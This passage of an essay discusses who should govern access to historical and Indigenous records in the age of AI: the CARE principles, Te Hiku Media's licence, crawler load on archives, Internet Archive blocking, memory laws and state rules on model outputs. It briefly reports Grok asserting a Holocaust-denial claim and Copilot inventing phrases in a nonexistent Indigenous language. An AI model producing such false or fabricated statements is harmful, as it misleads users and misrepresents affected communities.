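The CARE principles (2019) are meant for Indigenous peoples everywhere. They answer an earlier standard for scientific data, FAIR, which asks that data be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable and has nothing to offer on whom the data describe. CARE stands for:

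- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of their data.
- **Authority to control:** they should govern that use.
- **Responsibility:** those who work with the data should be able to show how the work supports self-determination.
- **Ethics:** the rights and wellbeing of the people concerned should come first at every stage.

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance's *CARE Directs Us Home* calls CARE a minimum standard and gives priority to a community's own rules where they exist. It also applies the principles to data collected long ago, which would include the 1931 disc.

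In 2006 a group of Native and non-Native archivists, librarians, curators and scholars met in Flagstaff, Arizona, and drafted the Protocols for Native American Archival Materials. The Protocols ask archives to tell communities what they hold, consult them about sensitive material, add the community's own account to catalogue descriptions, and in some cases return records or supply copies. Under the Protocols, an archive might restrict the mourning song even though the anthropologist asked for no restriction. The Society of American Archivists did not endorse the Protocols until 2018, after years of debate in which some members argued that they conflicted with equal access.

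In its 2019 Tandanya-Adelaide Declaration, the International Council on Archives asked archivists to accept Indigenous ways of keeping and vouching for memory alongside written documents, to rethink who owns colonial records, and to share decisions about access. This departs sharply from the council's 1996 code, which describes an impartial archivist who serves all users alike. Neither document is binding on archives or AI companies.

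### Labels, passwords and provenance

The non-profit Local Contexts supplies the best-known tools for following these principles in a catalogue. According to its *Grounding Indigenous Rights*, communities apply Labels, which they can customise to name themselves and set out their rules for access, use and circulation. The singer's nation could attach a Label explaining, in its own words, that the song belongs to one clan.

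Institutions and researchers can't apply Labels, so they use Notices, which have fixed wording. One Notice marks records that may carry cultural rights and responsibilities, and another does the same for data from plants, animals and land. A third marks records whose attribution is incomplete or wrong, and a fourth shows that the institution is open to collaboration. Local Contexts says a community's Label may later replace a Notice.

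Labels and Notices inform people but don't restrict access, so anyone who can open the page can still play the song. Uptake is also modest. The online Hub for making them turned five in November 2026, and Local Contexts counts 58 institutions, 194 researchers and 51 communities among its users, while the United States alone recognises more than 570 tribes.

Mukurtu, a free archive program, blocks users from items they don't qualify to see. It grew out of work in the 2000s between the Warumungu people of central Australia and the American scholar Kimberly Christen. An administrator gives each item one or more cultural protocols, such as "women only" or "this family", and gives each user the protocols that fit. If a song were restricted to the singer's clan, a member of that clan could log in and hear it, while a neighbour from another clan, or a web crawler with no account, would get nothing.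 Somebody in the community has to decide which protocols fit each person, and the answer changes as people marry, age and die.

The newest tool is a technical standard for provenance, which the engineering body IEEE (2025) published on November 14, 2025. It calls for disclosure of Indigenous peoples' relationships to data, along with information that helps them take part in decisions about how the data is used now and in the future. In *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard* (Baker, 2025), Stephanie Russo Carroll, an Ahtna scholar who chaired the working group, explains that provenance should also record how the data may have changed over time. Archivists have traditionally listed the anthropologist as the creator of a recording like the mourning song, but an entry in the spirit of the standard would also name the singer's people.

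The standard counts machines and algorithms as "data actors" but makes the humans in charge responsible for them. It covers historical collections as well as future data. However, it is what IEEE calls a recommended practice, meaning advice that developers can ignore without breaking any rule.

### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a radio station in Kaitāia in the far north of New Zealand, is the movement's best evidence that it can do more than say no. The station began in 1990 and belongs collectively to five tribes (Ngāti Kuri, Te Aupōuri, Ngai Takoto, Te Rarawa and Ngāti Kahu), according to a release carried by RNZ (2024). Its broadcasts became the largest archive in the tribal radio network. In 2018 it asked the public to read Māori sentences aloud, and in ten days about 2,500 people gave it some 300 hours of speech matched to text, the material needed to train a speech recogniser.

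Companies wanted the recordings. Lionbridge, an American data firm, offered to pay for Māori speech by the hour, and Te Hiku refused. Its leaders remembered that schools had beaten children for speaking Māori, and they didn't want foreign firms selling the language back to those children's descendants.

Te Hiku instead wrote its own licence, called Kaitiakitanga after the Māori word for guardianship. Contributors keep ownership of their recordings, and the licence bans uses such as discrimination and surveillance, The Spinoff reports. Outsiders get access only if their purposes fit Māori customs and values. The UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, reports that the licence governs all of Te Hiku's outside partnerships. Te Hiku itself accepted similar terms when it obtained archived recordings in 2024. Those terms ruled out financial gain and any reuse beyond what the parties had agreed.

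The recogniser works. Leoni, Steven and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies*, report that the training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000 and that the word error rate fell from 27% to 10%. The rate is

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the words that the software substitutes, drops and wrongly inserts, and $N$ is the number of words in a correct transcript. RNZ's *Why Google Maps can't pronounce Māori place names* (2024) gives an accuracy of 92% for Te Hiku's tools. Te Hiku built the benchmark behind the error rate itself, so these figures don't show how it compares with other companies' systems. It also used American software, first Mozilla's and then Nvidia's. What it kept at home was the data and the decision to release.

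That decision mattered when a new version of the recogniser had a better error rate but began to write *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which is gibberish. Many speakers in the far north pronounce the Māori *wh*, usually an f sound, as *h*, so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo" but keeps its spelling. The language specialists held the new version back. They accepted another fault, confusing *ko* and *kua*, because either word gave a grammatical sentence. The engineers suspected that the spelling fault came from 930 hours of English they had added to the training data, since English spells an h sound with the letter h. They added about 90 hours of speech rich in regional variation and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between languages. This fixed the spelling, and the error rate improved again.

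A company that looked only at the error rate would have shipped the version that misspelled its own region's speech. The refusal to sell did not, however, keep Māori out of other people's models. OpenAI trained Whisper, its 2022 speech recogniser, on web audio that included more than a thousand hours of Māori.

### Invented words and teachings

General-purpose chatbots have been handling Indigenous languages badly. Ali Mehdi of Heritage Lab, a non-profit in Inuit northern Quebec, says users have asked ChatGPT questions in Inuktitut and got gibberish back (Baker, 2026, *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say*). Models also mistranslate Hawaiian stories and leave out the *ʻokina*, the mark for a consonant, according to research cited in *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026).

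Some AI inventions falsely appear to carry Indigenous cultural authority. For *What teachers need to know before using AI for Indigenous education*, Alterator, Maddox and colleagues (2025) asked Microsoft Copilot for a Welcome to Country, an Aboriginal ceremony that only elders can give. Copilot's response offered an acknowledgement instead, but included phrases in an Indigenous language that doesn't exist. In January, *Social media accounts featuring AI-generated Indigenous host slammed as 'digital Blackface'* (Guenzler, 2026) reported on "Jarren", an AI-generated Aboriginal storyteller with close to 200,000 followers. A South African man living in New Zealand runs the account.

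People have also sold AI-made vocabulary books under the names of invented authors. The First Peoples' Cultural Council, a public body in British Columbia, and the Endangered Languages Project warn about these books in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Indigenous Language Revitalization*, a statement written with Pine (2026). They argue that false material does most harm to languages with few fluent speakers, presumably because a learner may know nobody who can correct it.

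Models produce gibberish in Inuktitut largely because so little of the language is online. Mehdi blames companies that took Inuit data without consent, but that is a separate complaint, because a model can be trained without permission and still be fluent, as models are in English. If communities withhold more data, outside models may get worse at their languages.

Their answer is to build their own systems. Up Here's *Safe Mode* (2026) reports that a language committee at Heritage Lab checks every word in its system, which runs on a computer the size of a toaster. In the Yukon, the First Nation of Na-Cho Nyäk Dun has six fluent speakers of its dialect left. It plans to have AI propose words for things the language has never named, which elders will then accept or reject. Since this plan also has a machine inventing words, the objection to Copilot's phrases seems to be that no elder was there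 to reject them.

These systems have limits. A closed dictionary can give the Algonquin word for beaver, *amik*, but can't use it in a sentence, and Heritage Lab has no steady long-term funding. Some builders also choose to limit what their tools reveal. Shani Gwin, a Métis entrepreneur in Edmonton, told The Canadian Press that her program flags false claims about Indigenous peoples but won't share traditional teachings (Calgary Journal, 2026).

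### Who speaks for the community

Microsoft worked with the government of Nunavut to add two Inuit languages to its translator. The government hired speakers to check the results, and many people welcomed a tool they could use in clinics and at work. Northerners in the AI sector objected that the government had handed its data to Big Tech. Both sides could appeal to self-determination, because most of Nunavut's voters are Inuit but the government serves all residents and is not specifically an Inuit body.

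The movement replies that a people should settle such disputes itself. *Enhancing Stewardship* leaves each community to define its own membership, and the Global Indigenous Data Alliance directs outsiders to local rules. This is a good reply to a company that treats disagreement within a community as permission to use its records, just as disagreement among Canadians doesn't entitle foreigners to take Canada's files.

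It works less well when the dispute is about who governs. Some First Nations have both hereditary chiefs and elected councils set up under Canadian law, and the two don't always agree. Pine and the two organisations want companies to explain how they check that a speaker has the authority to share a community's information, but a company can check this only if the community agrees on who grants that authority. Authority is also harder to establish when a person belongs to several communities. When the computer scientist Te Taka Keegan built a synthetic Māori voice from one woman's speech, he asked all three of her tribes about its guardianship.

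Some members of a community may want openness. Suppose the singer's granddaughter, who lives in Toronto, wants the song online so that her children can learn it. OCAP treats a community's ownership as similar to a person's, but a community's members can disagree with each other. *Enhancing Stewardship* replies that human rights law focuses on individuals and so keeps silencing minority cultures. This is a reason to add collective rights, but it doesn't show that they should always win. Te Hiku's approach is more helpful because contributors own what they recorded, while the organisation guards the collection. On that model, the granddaughter could publish a song of her own but would need the clan's agreement to publish the 1931 disc.

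A harder case arises when a community member records an account of abuse by her own council. The four OCAP principles contain no exception for her. They need one, because a council that could control information about its own conduct would have the power that Jenkinson's critics objected to government departments having.

### Whether other groups can make the same claim

Churches, diasporas and whole nations also have records that outsiders took or misused. But Carroll, Duarte and Liboiron (Data & Society, 2024) argue that Indigenous peoples are self-governing and signed treaties as self-governing peoples, and that settlers wrongly treat them as minorities within the state. On this view, an ethnic or religious minority may deserve protection but doesn't have sovereignty.

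Treaties alone can't determine which communities have a claim over their records. Australia never signed one with its Aboriginal peoples, and most First Nations in British Columbia had none for most of the province's history. The arguments from consent and group harm don't depend on sovereignty. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance notes interest in applying the CARE principles to other groups, and cites work on the genetics of Europe's Roma, who have no state or treaty, and on data about people caught up in war.

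The most defensible position accepts only part of the communities' claim. Roma families could reasonably demand to be consulted and to be protected from harmful uses of their records, without gaining a government's power to refuse. A church has a weaker case for controlling its founder's letters, especially against former members who want to show what he did to them.

### When a crawler ignores the label

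Meta built speech systems for four Indigenous languages of Canada from recordings made by a religious publisher, apparently against the publisher's terms, according to Pine and the two organisations. It released them without the knowledge or permission of the people whose voices it had used. A Label on the publisher's website would probably have made no difference, because software that collects text and sound for training can easily leave behind the Label's icon and the paragraph next to it.

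Malloy would require agencies that buy or fund AI to have a plan for Native data, agreed through real consultation with tribes. The plan would state who can use the data, how long they can keep them, and what happens if they break the terms. This could bind vendors who want public contracts, but a company that has already scraped the web can do without them. *IKTRACE* (2026) reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project has pursued scraped material directly and in one case demanded its deletion from AI repositories.

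Pine and the two organisations advise communities to publish terms of use, install defences against scraping, and consider taking some language data off the public web. Passwords stop crawlers better than Labels do, but they also keep out the granddaughter in Toronto until somebody gives her an account. Advocates don't ask every community to close its records. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) reports that Indigenous activists in Mexico defend a collective right to decide whether a language enters an AI model and on what terms, which leaves them free to agree.

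## The case for open access to the whole record

Advocates of open access think nobody should have the power to withhold records, or at least not permanently. Archivists and communities of origin both want that power, and advocates can accept that some closures protect vulnerable people. But people can also use the same power to protect themselves, and outsiders can't easily tell why a record was closed, because the evidence is in the closed file.

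### Why closure tends to help the powerful

Catholic canon law requires every diocese to keep a secret archive, to which only the bishop has the key. In 2018 a Pennsylvania grand jury reported on half a million pages of internal records from six dioceses. It found credible allegations against more than 300 priests and could identify more than 1,000 child victims. The dioceses had created the records and kept them in order, and the files were full of sensitive personal information. By the usual tests that made the dioceses well-qualified custodians, but they also had the strongest motive of anyone to keep the files closed.

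Institutions can also change what they have already published. One journalist quoted in Fight for the Future's *20,000+ Call on The Atlantic, New York Times, and USA Today* (2026) reported on misleading statements in a Vancouver police press release. The department then changed the release and accused him of falsifying information, so he turned to the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.

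Restrictions also favour researchers with money and connections. For about forty years a small team of editors controlled the unpublished Dead Sea Scrolls, Jewish manuscripts roughly two thousand years old. Some editors gave texts to their own doctoral students, while senior scholars elsewhere couldn't get photographs. In 1991 the Huntington Library in California opened its set of photographs to outside scholars, and the monopoly soon ended. Some of the later work was contentious, but other people could now check it.

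If most people ask a chatbot first, they won't learn about material that archives keep out of it, or notice that it is missing. A fellow at Virginia Tech describes inheriting about 3,000 letters, programmes, photographs and recordings from a grandmother, the Puerto Rican soprano Olga Iglesias, who sang for the cellist Pablo Casals. The fellow has digitised most of them, but a scanned letter that hasn't been catalogued is about as hard to find as the paper original.

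In this case, cataloguing stopped because a grant ended halfway through the project and the family ran out of money, not because anyone used a veto. I suspect far more of the past is missing from AI systems for reasons like this than because someone refused permission, and abolishing vetoes would do nothing about it.

### A right to be remembered

In *The Right to Be Remembered*, Zhavoronkov, Wilczok and Yampolskiy (2025) respond to the worry about omission by arguing that people have a right for their scientific, cultural and social contributions to stay accessible in the digital systems that increasingly determine what counts as knowledge. A search engine lists sources that readers can compare, but a chatbot usually gives a single fluent answer. Since models recall rare subjects worst, people who left few digital traces are the first to be omitted.

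They cite a study of 496,665 biomedical articles published between 1966 and 2015. Only about 40% of the articles had a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles. For Russia, Ukraine and Thailand, the share was 2% or less. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an article without a DOI can still be online and in a training set.

Zhavoronkov and colleagues hold AI companies mainly responsible for omissions, because the companies choose and filter the training data and decide whether answers come with sources. They want models to credit the researchers and communities whose work an answer draws on, and to signal when they have no reliable answer. Most archivists would probably agree with all of this.

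Article 17 of the EU's data protection law sometimes lets people have accurate data about themselves erased, for instance after they withdraw consent. The law already makes exceptions for historical research. Zhavoronkov and colleagues go further, arguing controversially that the collective interest in a complete history should generally outweigh such requests in large AI models. They also want developers to build the entire digital legacy of the dead into these models.

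Under this right, if the cannery worker died in 2027, the nine minutes about her brother that she closed until 2045 would be part of her digital legacy, and he might still be alive to hear a chatbot repeat them. She could not have declined to be remembered. A right that its holder can't waive is really a claim that the public has on her, and its supporters should defend it as one. The public has a strong claim on a minister's letters but a weak one on a worker's confession about her family, and enforcing the weak claim would discourage other people from making recordings.

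Zhavoronkov and colleagues also accept that remembrance means keeping only "meaningful, contextually grounded human contribution", not all data. Someone has to decide which contributions are meaningful, which makes that person a gatekeeper.

### Publicly owned models

If private companies are responsible for the omissions, one remedy is to stop depending on them. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for a "public option" in AI, meaning models that public bodies build and answer for. Such a model would suit historical research because scholars could inspect its training data and keep using the same version for years, whereas a company can change or withdraw its model halfway through a project.

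Price is another reason. In *Archaeology in the AI Era*, Kansa (2026) warns archaeologists that investors are subsidising today's commercial services and that prices will probably rise once users depend on them. Kansa is the technology director of Open Context, a non-profit that publishes archaeological data. He is also unsure whether poorly funded researchers should train their own models, because a model with better training data would still produce false information.

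Public bodies can build such models. In September 2025, two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a general-purpose model with open weights and documented training data. They trained it on about 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in more than a thousand languages. Economists at the University of Zurich and their colleagues have built Ranke-4B, a family of much smaller models for historical research. They trained each version only on text from before a certain date, such as 1913. Because the models repeat the racism of their sources, the team planned to limit access to scholars.

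### What libraries have released

The best-known open collection for training AI models is Institutional Books, which Harvard released in June 2025. It holds the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes that Google had scanned from Harvard's library, about 242 billion tokens in more than 250 languages. Fewer than half of the volumes are in English. Microsoft and OpenAI helped fund the work. Anyone could download the first release after accepting terms that ruled out commercial use and redistribution.

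Nearly a million books is an enormous library but a small part of a large model's training text. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, and these books would have made up less than 2% of them.

In 2023, Dell and colleagues released *American Stories*, a collection of article texts from nearly 20 million scanned pages of old American newspapers in the Library of Congress. The French company Pleias led work on *Common Corpus*, which combines old books and newspapers with official documents, scientific papers and computer code. It contains about two trillion tokens, all in the public domain or under licences that allow reuse. English and French are its biggest languages.

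Some national libraries train models themselves. Sweden's national library retrained OpenAI's Whisper on about 50,000 hours of Swedish speech, which cut its errors in Swedish by 47% on average. The library gives the retrained model away, including for commercial use. Norway's national library receives a copy of nearly everything published in the country, although copyright stops it from republishing most of it. In 2024 its researchers compared models trained with and without copyrighted books and newspapers. Adding both improved the models' Norwegian, though fiction may have made it slightly worse. A library that can use only old, out-of-copyright text will therefore build a weaker model of its own language.

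### What openness now costs

Putting a collection online used to be cheap once someone had paid for the scanning. As Kansa notes, one person's download doesn't use up the file for anyone else. AI companies have undermined this by sending crawlers, programs that copy websites page by page, in such numbers that human readers can't reach the sites.

Weinberg (2025), in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline*, surveyed 43 libraries, museums, archives and hosting services in Europe, North America and Oceania. Traffic had risen at 39 of them, 27 of which blamed crawlers collecting AI training data. Another seven thought crawlers might have contributed. Many noticed only when their sites went down. Weinberg concedes that institutions in trouble were more likely to reply, so the figures can't show how common the problem is across the sector.

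A larger survey of open repositories, mostly collections of research papers and data, supports the same conclusion. Shearer and Walk (2025) received replies from 66 repositories for *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories*. More than 90% had trouble with aggressive crawlers, often several times a week, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory.

Crawlers are especially expensive for archives because of how websites store pages. A site keeps copies of its popular pages on fast servers close to readers and fetches the rest from a central store, which costs more. People mostly visit the popular pages, but crawlers request all of them. Fines Schlumberger (2026) reports in *L’enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l’IA* that in early 2025 bots accounted for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic at Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia.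 An archive consists almost entirely of pages that hardly anyone visits, so most crawler requests to it are the expensive kind.

The newest evidence suggests that the problem persists. Kansa cites figures from 2026 showing that Wikipedia blocks more than two billion bot requests a day. He spent about a week building defences for Open Context. *Dealing with AI Bots*, by Goldenberg-Hart, reports that the Confederation of Open Access Repositories, which ran the survey of 66 repositories, has since published a guide to countermeasures and concluded that there is no "silver bullet". Many sites now make visitors prove that they are human. Kansa expects these checks to send more people to chatbots, whose makers caused the problem.

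### News sites and the Internet Archive

Some publishers have blocked the Internet Archive because they fear AI companies will use it to take articles they couldn't take from the newspapers' own sites. The Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, has saved web pages since 1996 and now has more than a trillion in its Wayback Machine.

In January 2026 the journalism site Nieman Lab examined 1,167 news sites and found 241 whose crawler instructions barred at least one crawler that it linked to the Internet Archive. *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access* (Deck and Tameez, 2026) reports that the total had reached 382 sites in ten countries by May. Of these, 342 were local outlets, many owned by five of the seven largest local newspaper publishers in the United States. In late November, Fines Schlumberger still put the number at more than 340 American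 sites.

The real rise was probably smaller, because Deck and Tameez looked at extra sites and added crawler names in May. They also counted sites that block a crawler the Archive says it doesn't use. The sites' instructions to crawlers are only requests. In late 2025, The New York Times went further and imposed what the Wayback Machine's director, Mark Graham, calls a "hard block", according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*.

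The Times, quoted in MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard*, objects that the Wayback Machine gives AI companies "unfettered access" to its articles without authorisation. Publishers also want to sell their back catalogues to AI companies, as *News sites are locking out the Internet Archive to stop AI crawling* (2026) points out, and a free copy lowers the price. The Times licensed its articles to Amazon for AI use in 2025, so a company that pays can get articles that the Archive can't keep for historians.

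The Internet Archive's *FAQ* goes too far when it calls the publishers' fears unfounded on the grounds that none of them has produced evidence of an AI company taking its articles this way. The publishers haven't shown that they lost anything, but the route they worry about exists. When the Washington Post analysed a widely used training dataset in 2023, the Wayback Machine's address was among the 200 largest of its 15 million sources. In the same year, somebody knocked the Archive offline by requesting tens of thousands of its text files a second.

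Blocking the Internet Archive seems a bad way for a newspaper to keep AI companies from taking its articles. It does nothing to stop crawlers that visit the newspaper's site directly, and it shrinks the public record whether or not any AI company is deterred. The Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were gone ten years later. By the Archive's own analysis, the Wayback Machine has copies of only about 15% of the vanished pages in Pew's research.

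Suppose workers at the same cannery strike in 2026 and the town's newspaper, which blocks the Archive, covers it only online. If the owner closes the paper in 2031 and stops paying for the website, the reports may be gone. Something similar nearly happened to the San Francisco Bay Guardian, whose former online editor told Fight for the Future that many of its stories survive only in the Wayback Machine. EFF, a US digital rights group, notes that even while a newspaper is in business, the archived page is often the only reliable evidence of how a story first read. Graham recalls a senior researcher at the Times thanking him for material that the paper couldn't find in its own archives.

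### Who gains, and who never agreed

A student and Google may both download a million books, but only Google can train a leading model on them. Free access therefore gives the most help to the companies that need it least, while libraries pay for the servers. Kansa fears that readers will encounter open scholarship mainly through commercial chatbots, which remove much of its provenance and context.

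Closing collections doesn't obviously fix this. Google has already scanned the books, and large companies can pay for licences that students and small public projects can't afford. Charging for speed makes more sense. Wikimedia lets anyone read and reuse its articles for free but sells companies a fast, reliable feed. Libraries could do the same, and offer whole collections as single downloads so that crawlers have less reason to fetch them page by page. This only works with companies willing to cooperate, though Weinberg found no sign that crawlers behave differently when a collection has legal restrictions.

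The objection about consent is harder to answer. In 2019 IBM released a dataset of a million faces from photographs that Flickr users had shared under open licences. Many of those users hadn't imagined that anyone would use their pictures for facial recognition. The anthropologist's disc of the clan's mourning song is a worse case, because the singer never agreed to publication. Giving the song to everyone for free would not fix that, and under the CARE principles the decision about sharing it belongs to his people.

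Advocates of openness should concede this and ask who made each record and whom it is about. A diocese's files on its own conduct should be open even if the bishop objects, without the names of victims who want theirs removed. The singer's people should be able to keep the song closed. For the many records between these two cases, whoever wants closure should have to give a public reason and a date for reviewing the closure.

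The argument from omission also supports less than its advocates tend to assume. As with the cannery interview, retrieval does far more than training to bring a little-known record to users. An archive that refuses training therefore keeps very little from the public if it still allows retrieval, but a great deal if it refuses that too.

A publisher could likewise let the Internet Archive save its pages now and show them to the public later. The Guardian already does part of this. It lets the Archive's crawler in but keeps its articles out of the Archive's bulk data service and filters them from the Wayback Machine's public pages, according to WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026). This frustrates anyone who wants to read the archived articles today, but the copies will still exist if the newspaper closes.

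## The case for public authority, and what state control does to models

Archives, communities and newspapers can set conditions on the use of their records, but an AI company can ignore most of those conditions with few consequences. A state can fine the company, search its offices or close its service. In a democracy, voters can also remove the people who make the rules, which they can't do to an archivist or the head of an AI company.

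### What states already do

States run national archives, set school curricula and decide by law which official records the public may read. Some decisions about access require a state's authority. When East Germany collapsed, its secret police, the Stasi, left more than a hundred kilometres of files. In 1991 the parliament of reunified Germany gave people a legal right to read what the Stasi had written about them, which no archivist had the authority to do.

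If the police filmed the cannery picket line in 1962 and still have the film, the county archive can ask for it, but a legislature can order the police to hand it over. The legislature could also order AI companies to disclose which historical subjects their filters block.

Many of the records a government controls are about the government itself, so it has reasons to prefer some versions of the past. Elections help only when enough voters care. Both supporters and opponents of public authority can cite a French example. In February 2005 the French parliament passed a law requiring schools to acknowledge the "positive role" of the French presence overseas, especially in North Africa. Historians protested, and the government removed the clause within a year.

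### Laws against Holocaust denial

Memory laws require or forbid particular statements about the past. Those against Holocaust denial have the best justification. France's Gayssot Act (1990) makes it a crime to contest the Nazi crimes against humanity that courts judged at Nuremberg and afterwards. Judges had already tested the evidence, and the documentary record is enormous. Denial also amounts to calling survivors liars, and the people who spread it usually want to make antisemitism respectable. The law therefore protects living people as well as an account of events.

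But historians can defeat denial without such a law. England had none in 2000, when the writer David Irving lost a libel case against the American historian Deborah Lipstadt, who had called him a Holocaust denier. Expert witnesses compared his books with his sources and showed how he had distorted the sources.

A more serious worry is that other governments will imitate such laws. In 2014 Russia made it a crime to deny facts in the Nuremberg judgment or to spread knowingly false information about Soviet conduct in the Second World War. Two years later a court in Perm fined Vladimir Luzgin for reposting an article which stated that the Soviet Union and Germany had jointly attacked Poland in 1939. Both countries did invade Poland that September. The Russian law relies on Nuremberg, as the French law does, but the court used it to punish a man for repeating something well documented.

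The European Court of Human Rights set a limit on memory laws in *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015). Swiss courts had convicted Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, for calling the Armenian genocide an "international lie" at public events in Switzerland. The European Court ruled by ten votes to seven that the conviction violated his freedom of expression. It did not decide whether the killings that began in 1915 were genocide. The majority thought he had not called for hatred of Armenians and his words posed little danger in Switzerland. They distinguished his case from Holocaust denial, which they considered especially dangerous in countries that had lived through Nazi crimes, even when deniers present it as research.

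On this reasoning, what a state may forbid depends partly on where someone speaks and what the words are likely to do there. That test is easier to apply to a politician at a rally than to a model that answers people in Ankara, Yerevan and Geneva from the same weights. A developer can adjust answers by country, as search engines do with results, but this gives each government some control over its residents' view of the past. Applying the strictest law everywhere wouldn't avoid the problem, because Turkey has prosecuted people for affirming the same genocide.

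### Grok and the French inquiry

France is now testing its law on a chatbot. In November 2025 Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI built and which answers questions on his social network X, wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Grok later posted that the statement was false. Paris prosecutors added the episode to an existing inquiry into X.

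On February 3, 2026, French police searched X's Paris office together with Europol. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026), which draws on Deutsche Welle, reports that the inquiry covers Holocaust denial and sexualised images of women and children. Musk did not appear for questioning on April 20. In May the prosecutors handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, xAI and others under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Musk had denied the initial accusations and called the inquiry politically motivated.

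Reuters mentions child pornography and deepfakes but not Auschwitz, so the denial charge may now be a small part of the case. The judges seem to have moved slowly. In late August, Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the cybercrime section of the Paris prosecutor's office, was still calling, this time in a book, for Musk to be placed under formal investigation.

If the charge reaches trial, a court will have to decide who is legally responsible for a sentence that no employee wrote. A conviction could also lead developers to make their models refuse questions about gas chambers, since that is the easiest way to stay out of court, and a student who asks in good faith would then get no answer.

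The Grok case also tests whether states can bind companies. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes about at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that Grok generated in late 2025 and early 2026. Almost nobody defends such images as free expression. She asks what regulators can hope to achieve with more contested material if they can't enforce the EU's existing rules in this case. Her question applies to historical claims, which are among the most contested material.

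### China's rules

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. Article 4, which Pan and Xu (2026) quote in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, requires services to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion, harms "the nation's image" or undermines national unity, among other things. Under Article 17, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before launch. Companies completed the filing for 238 services in 2024. From April to July 2025, the regulator ran an enforcement campaign and reported that companies had tightened their filters on political content.

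The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (GB/T 45654-2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025, explains how to test a model for this process. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but companies that want to pass an assessment have a reason to follow it.

Under the standard, models should answer some questions about history. Developers write at least 500 test questions that a model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set includes at least 20 questions on China's history and 20 on "heroic martyrs", the people whom the state honours for dying in its service. Testers then draw at least 300 questions from each set. To pass, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second.

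The answers have to pass a separate test, in which at least 90% of sampled outputs must be free of 31 listed risks, including harming the national image. A model asked about the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's drive to industrialise in the late 1950s, may fail one test by refusing to answer and the other by describing the government's part in millions of deaths. A developer can most safely pass both tests by training the model to give the official account. The law is stricter still on martyrs. Since 2021, Chinese courts have been able to jail people for up to three years for insulting them.

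The standard also limits what a model can learn. Developers must sample each source of training data and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". An archive of dissidents' letters would almost certainly fail, so the developer would have to leave out all of it, including any letters about ordinary subjects such as the harvest.

### American rules on accuracy

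The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), Executive Order 14319, allows US federal agencies to buy only language models that "prioritize historical accuracy" and do not serve "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Its example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers when users asked for pictures. This complaint is fair because such pictures misinform people about the past.

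But the order also lists "systemic racism" among the concepts that make up DEI. Many historians use the term for things like the federal maps of the 1930s that marked Black neighbourhoods as bad risks for mortgages. A model that explained the maps this way could be historically accurate and still look ideological to an official applying the order. Neither requirement lists the claims a model must make or avoid, so whether a model complies depends heavily on who judges it.

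*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued as memorandum M-26-04, turned the order into instructions for agencies. It requires compliance terms in new contracts for language models and gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their procedures. Vendors must supply basic documentation and a way for users to report violations. The memorandum exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the budget director decides otherwise.

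Agencies have carried this out differently. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, still required historical accuracy in its June 2026 draft of a contract clause, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) quotes a final version that asks only for "reasonable efforts" towards "accuracy" and mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles". The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend their use at any time. The Pentagon has kept closer to the original. Its October 20, 2026, memo calls compliance with the White House's directives mandatory and supplies contract templates, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

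The same administration's treatment of museums gives some evidence of how it judges accuracy. In March 2025 President Trump signed an order, covering museums, parks and landmarks, on "truth and sanity" in American history. In July 2026 the National Park Service changed panels in Philadelphia about nine people George Washington enslaved. Two Black heritage groups sued in November to restore the originals, according to Newsweek's *Trump hit with lawsuit over changes to slavery exhibit* (2026).

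Also in July, the White House horrified some historians with a 162-page report it published on the Smithsonian, the national museum body, according to The Irish Times' *Smithsonian Museum targeted by Trump administration* (2026). Trump then ordered signs telling visitors to the Smithsonian's American history museum that some exhibits are inaccurate, according to ABC News' *Trump orders new signs outside Smithsonian saying some exhibits are inaccurate* (2026).

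Elections may yet limit this. *Democrats Vow to Shield Smithsonian From Any Trump Overhaul* (Kroll, 2026) describes a White House staffer's draft list of 25 possible changes to the same museum. Twenty months after the order, Chellie Pingree, the Democrat due to chair the House subcommittee that controls the Smithsonian's funding, promised to investigate.

### What Chinese models refuse to answer

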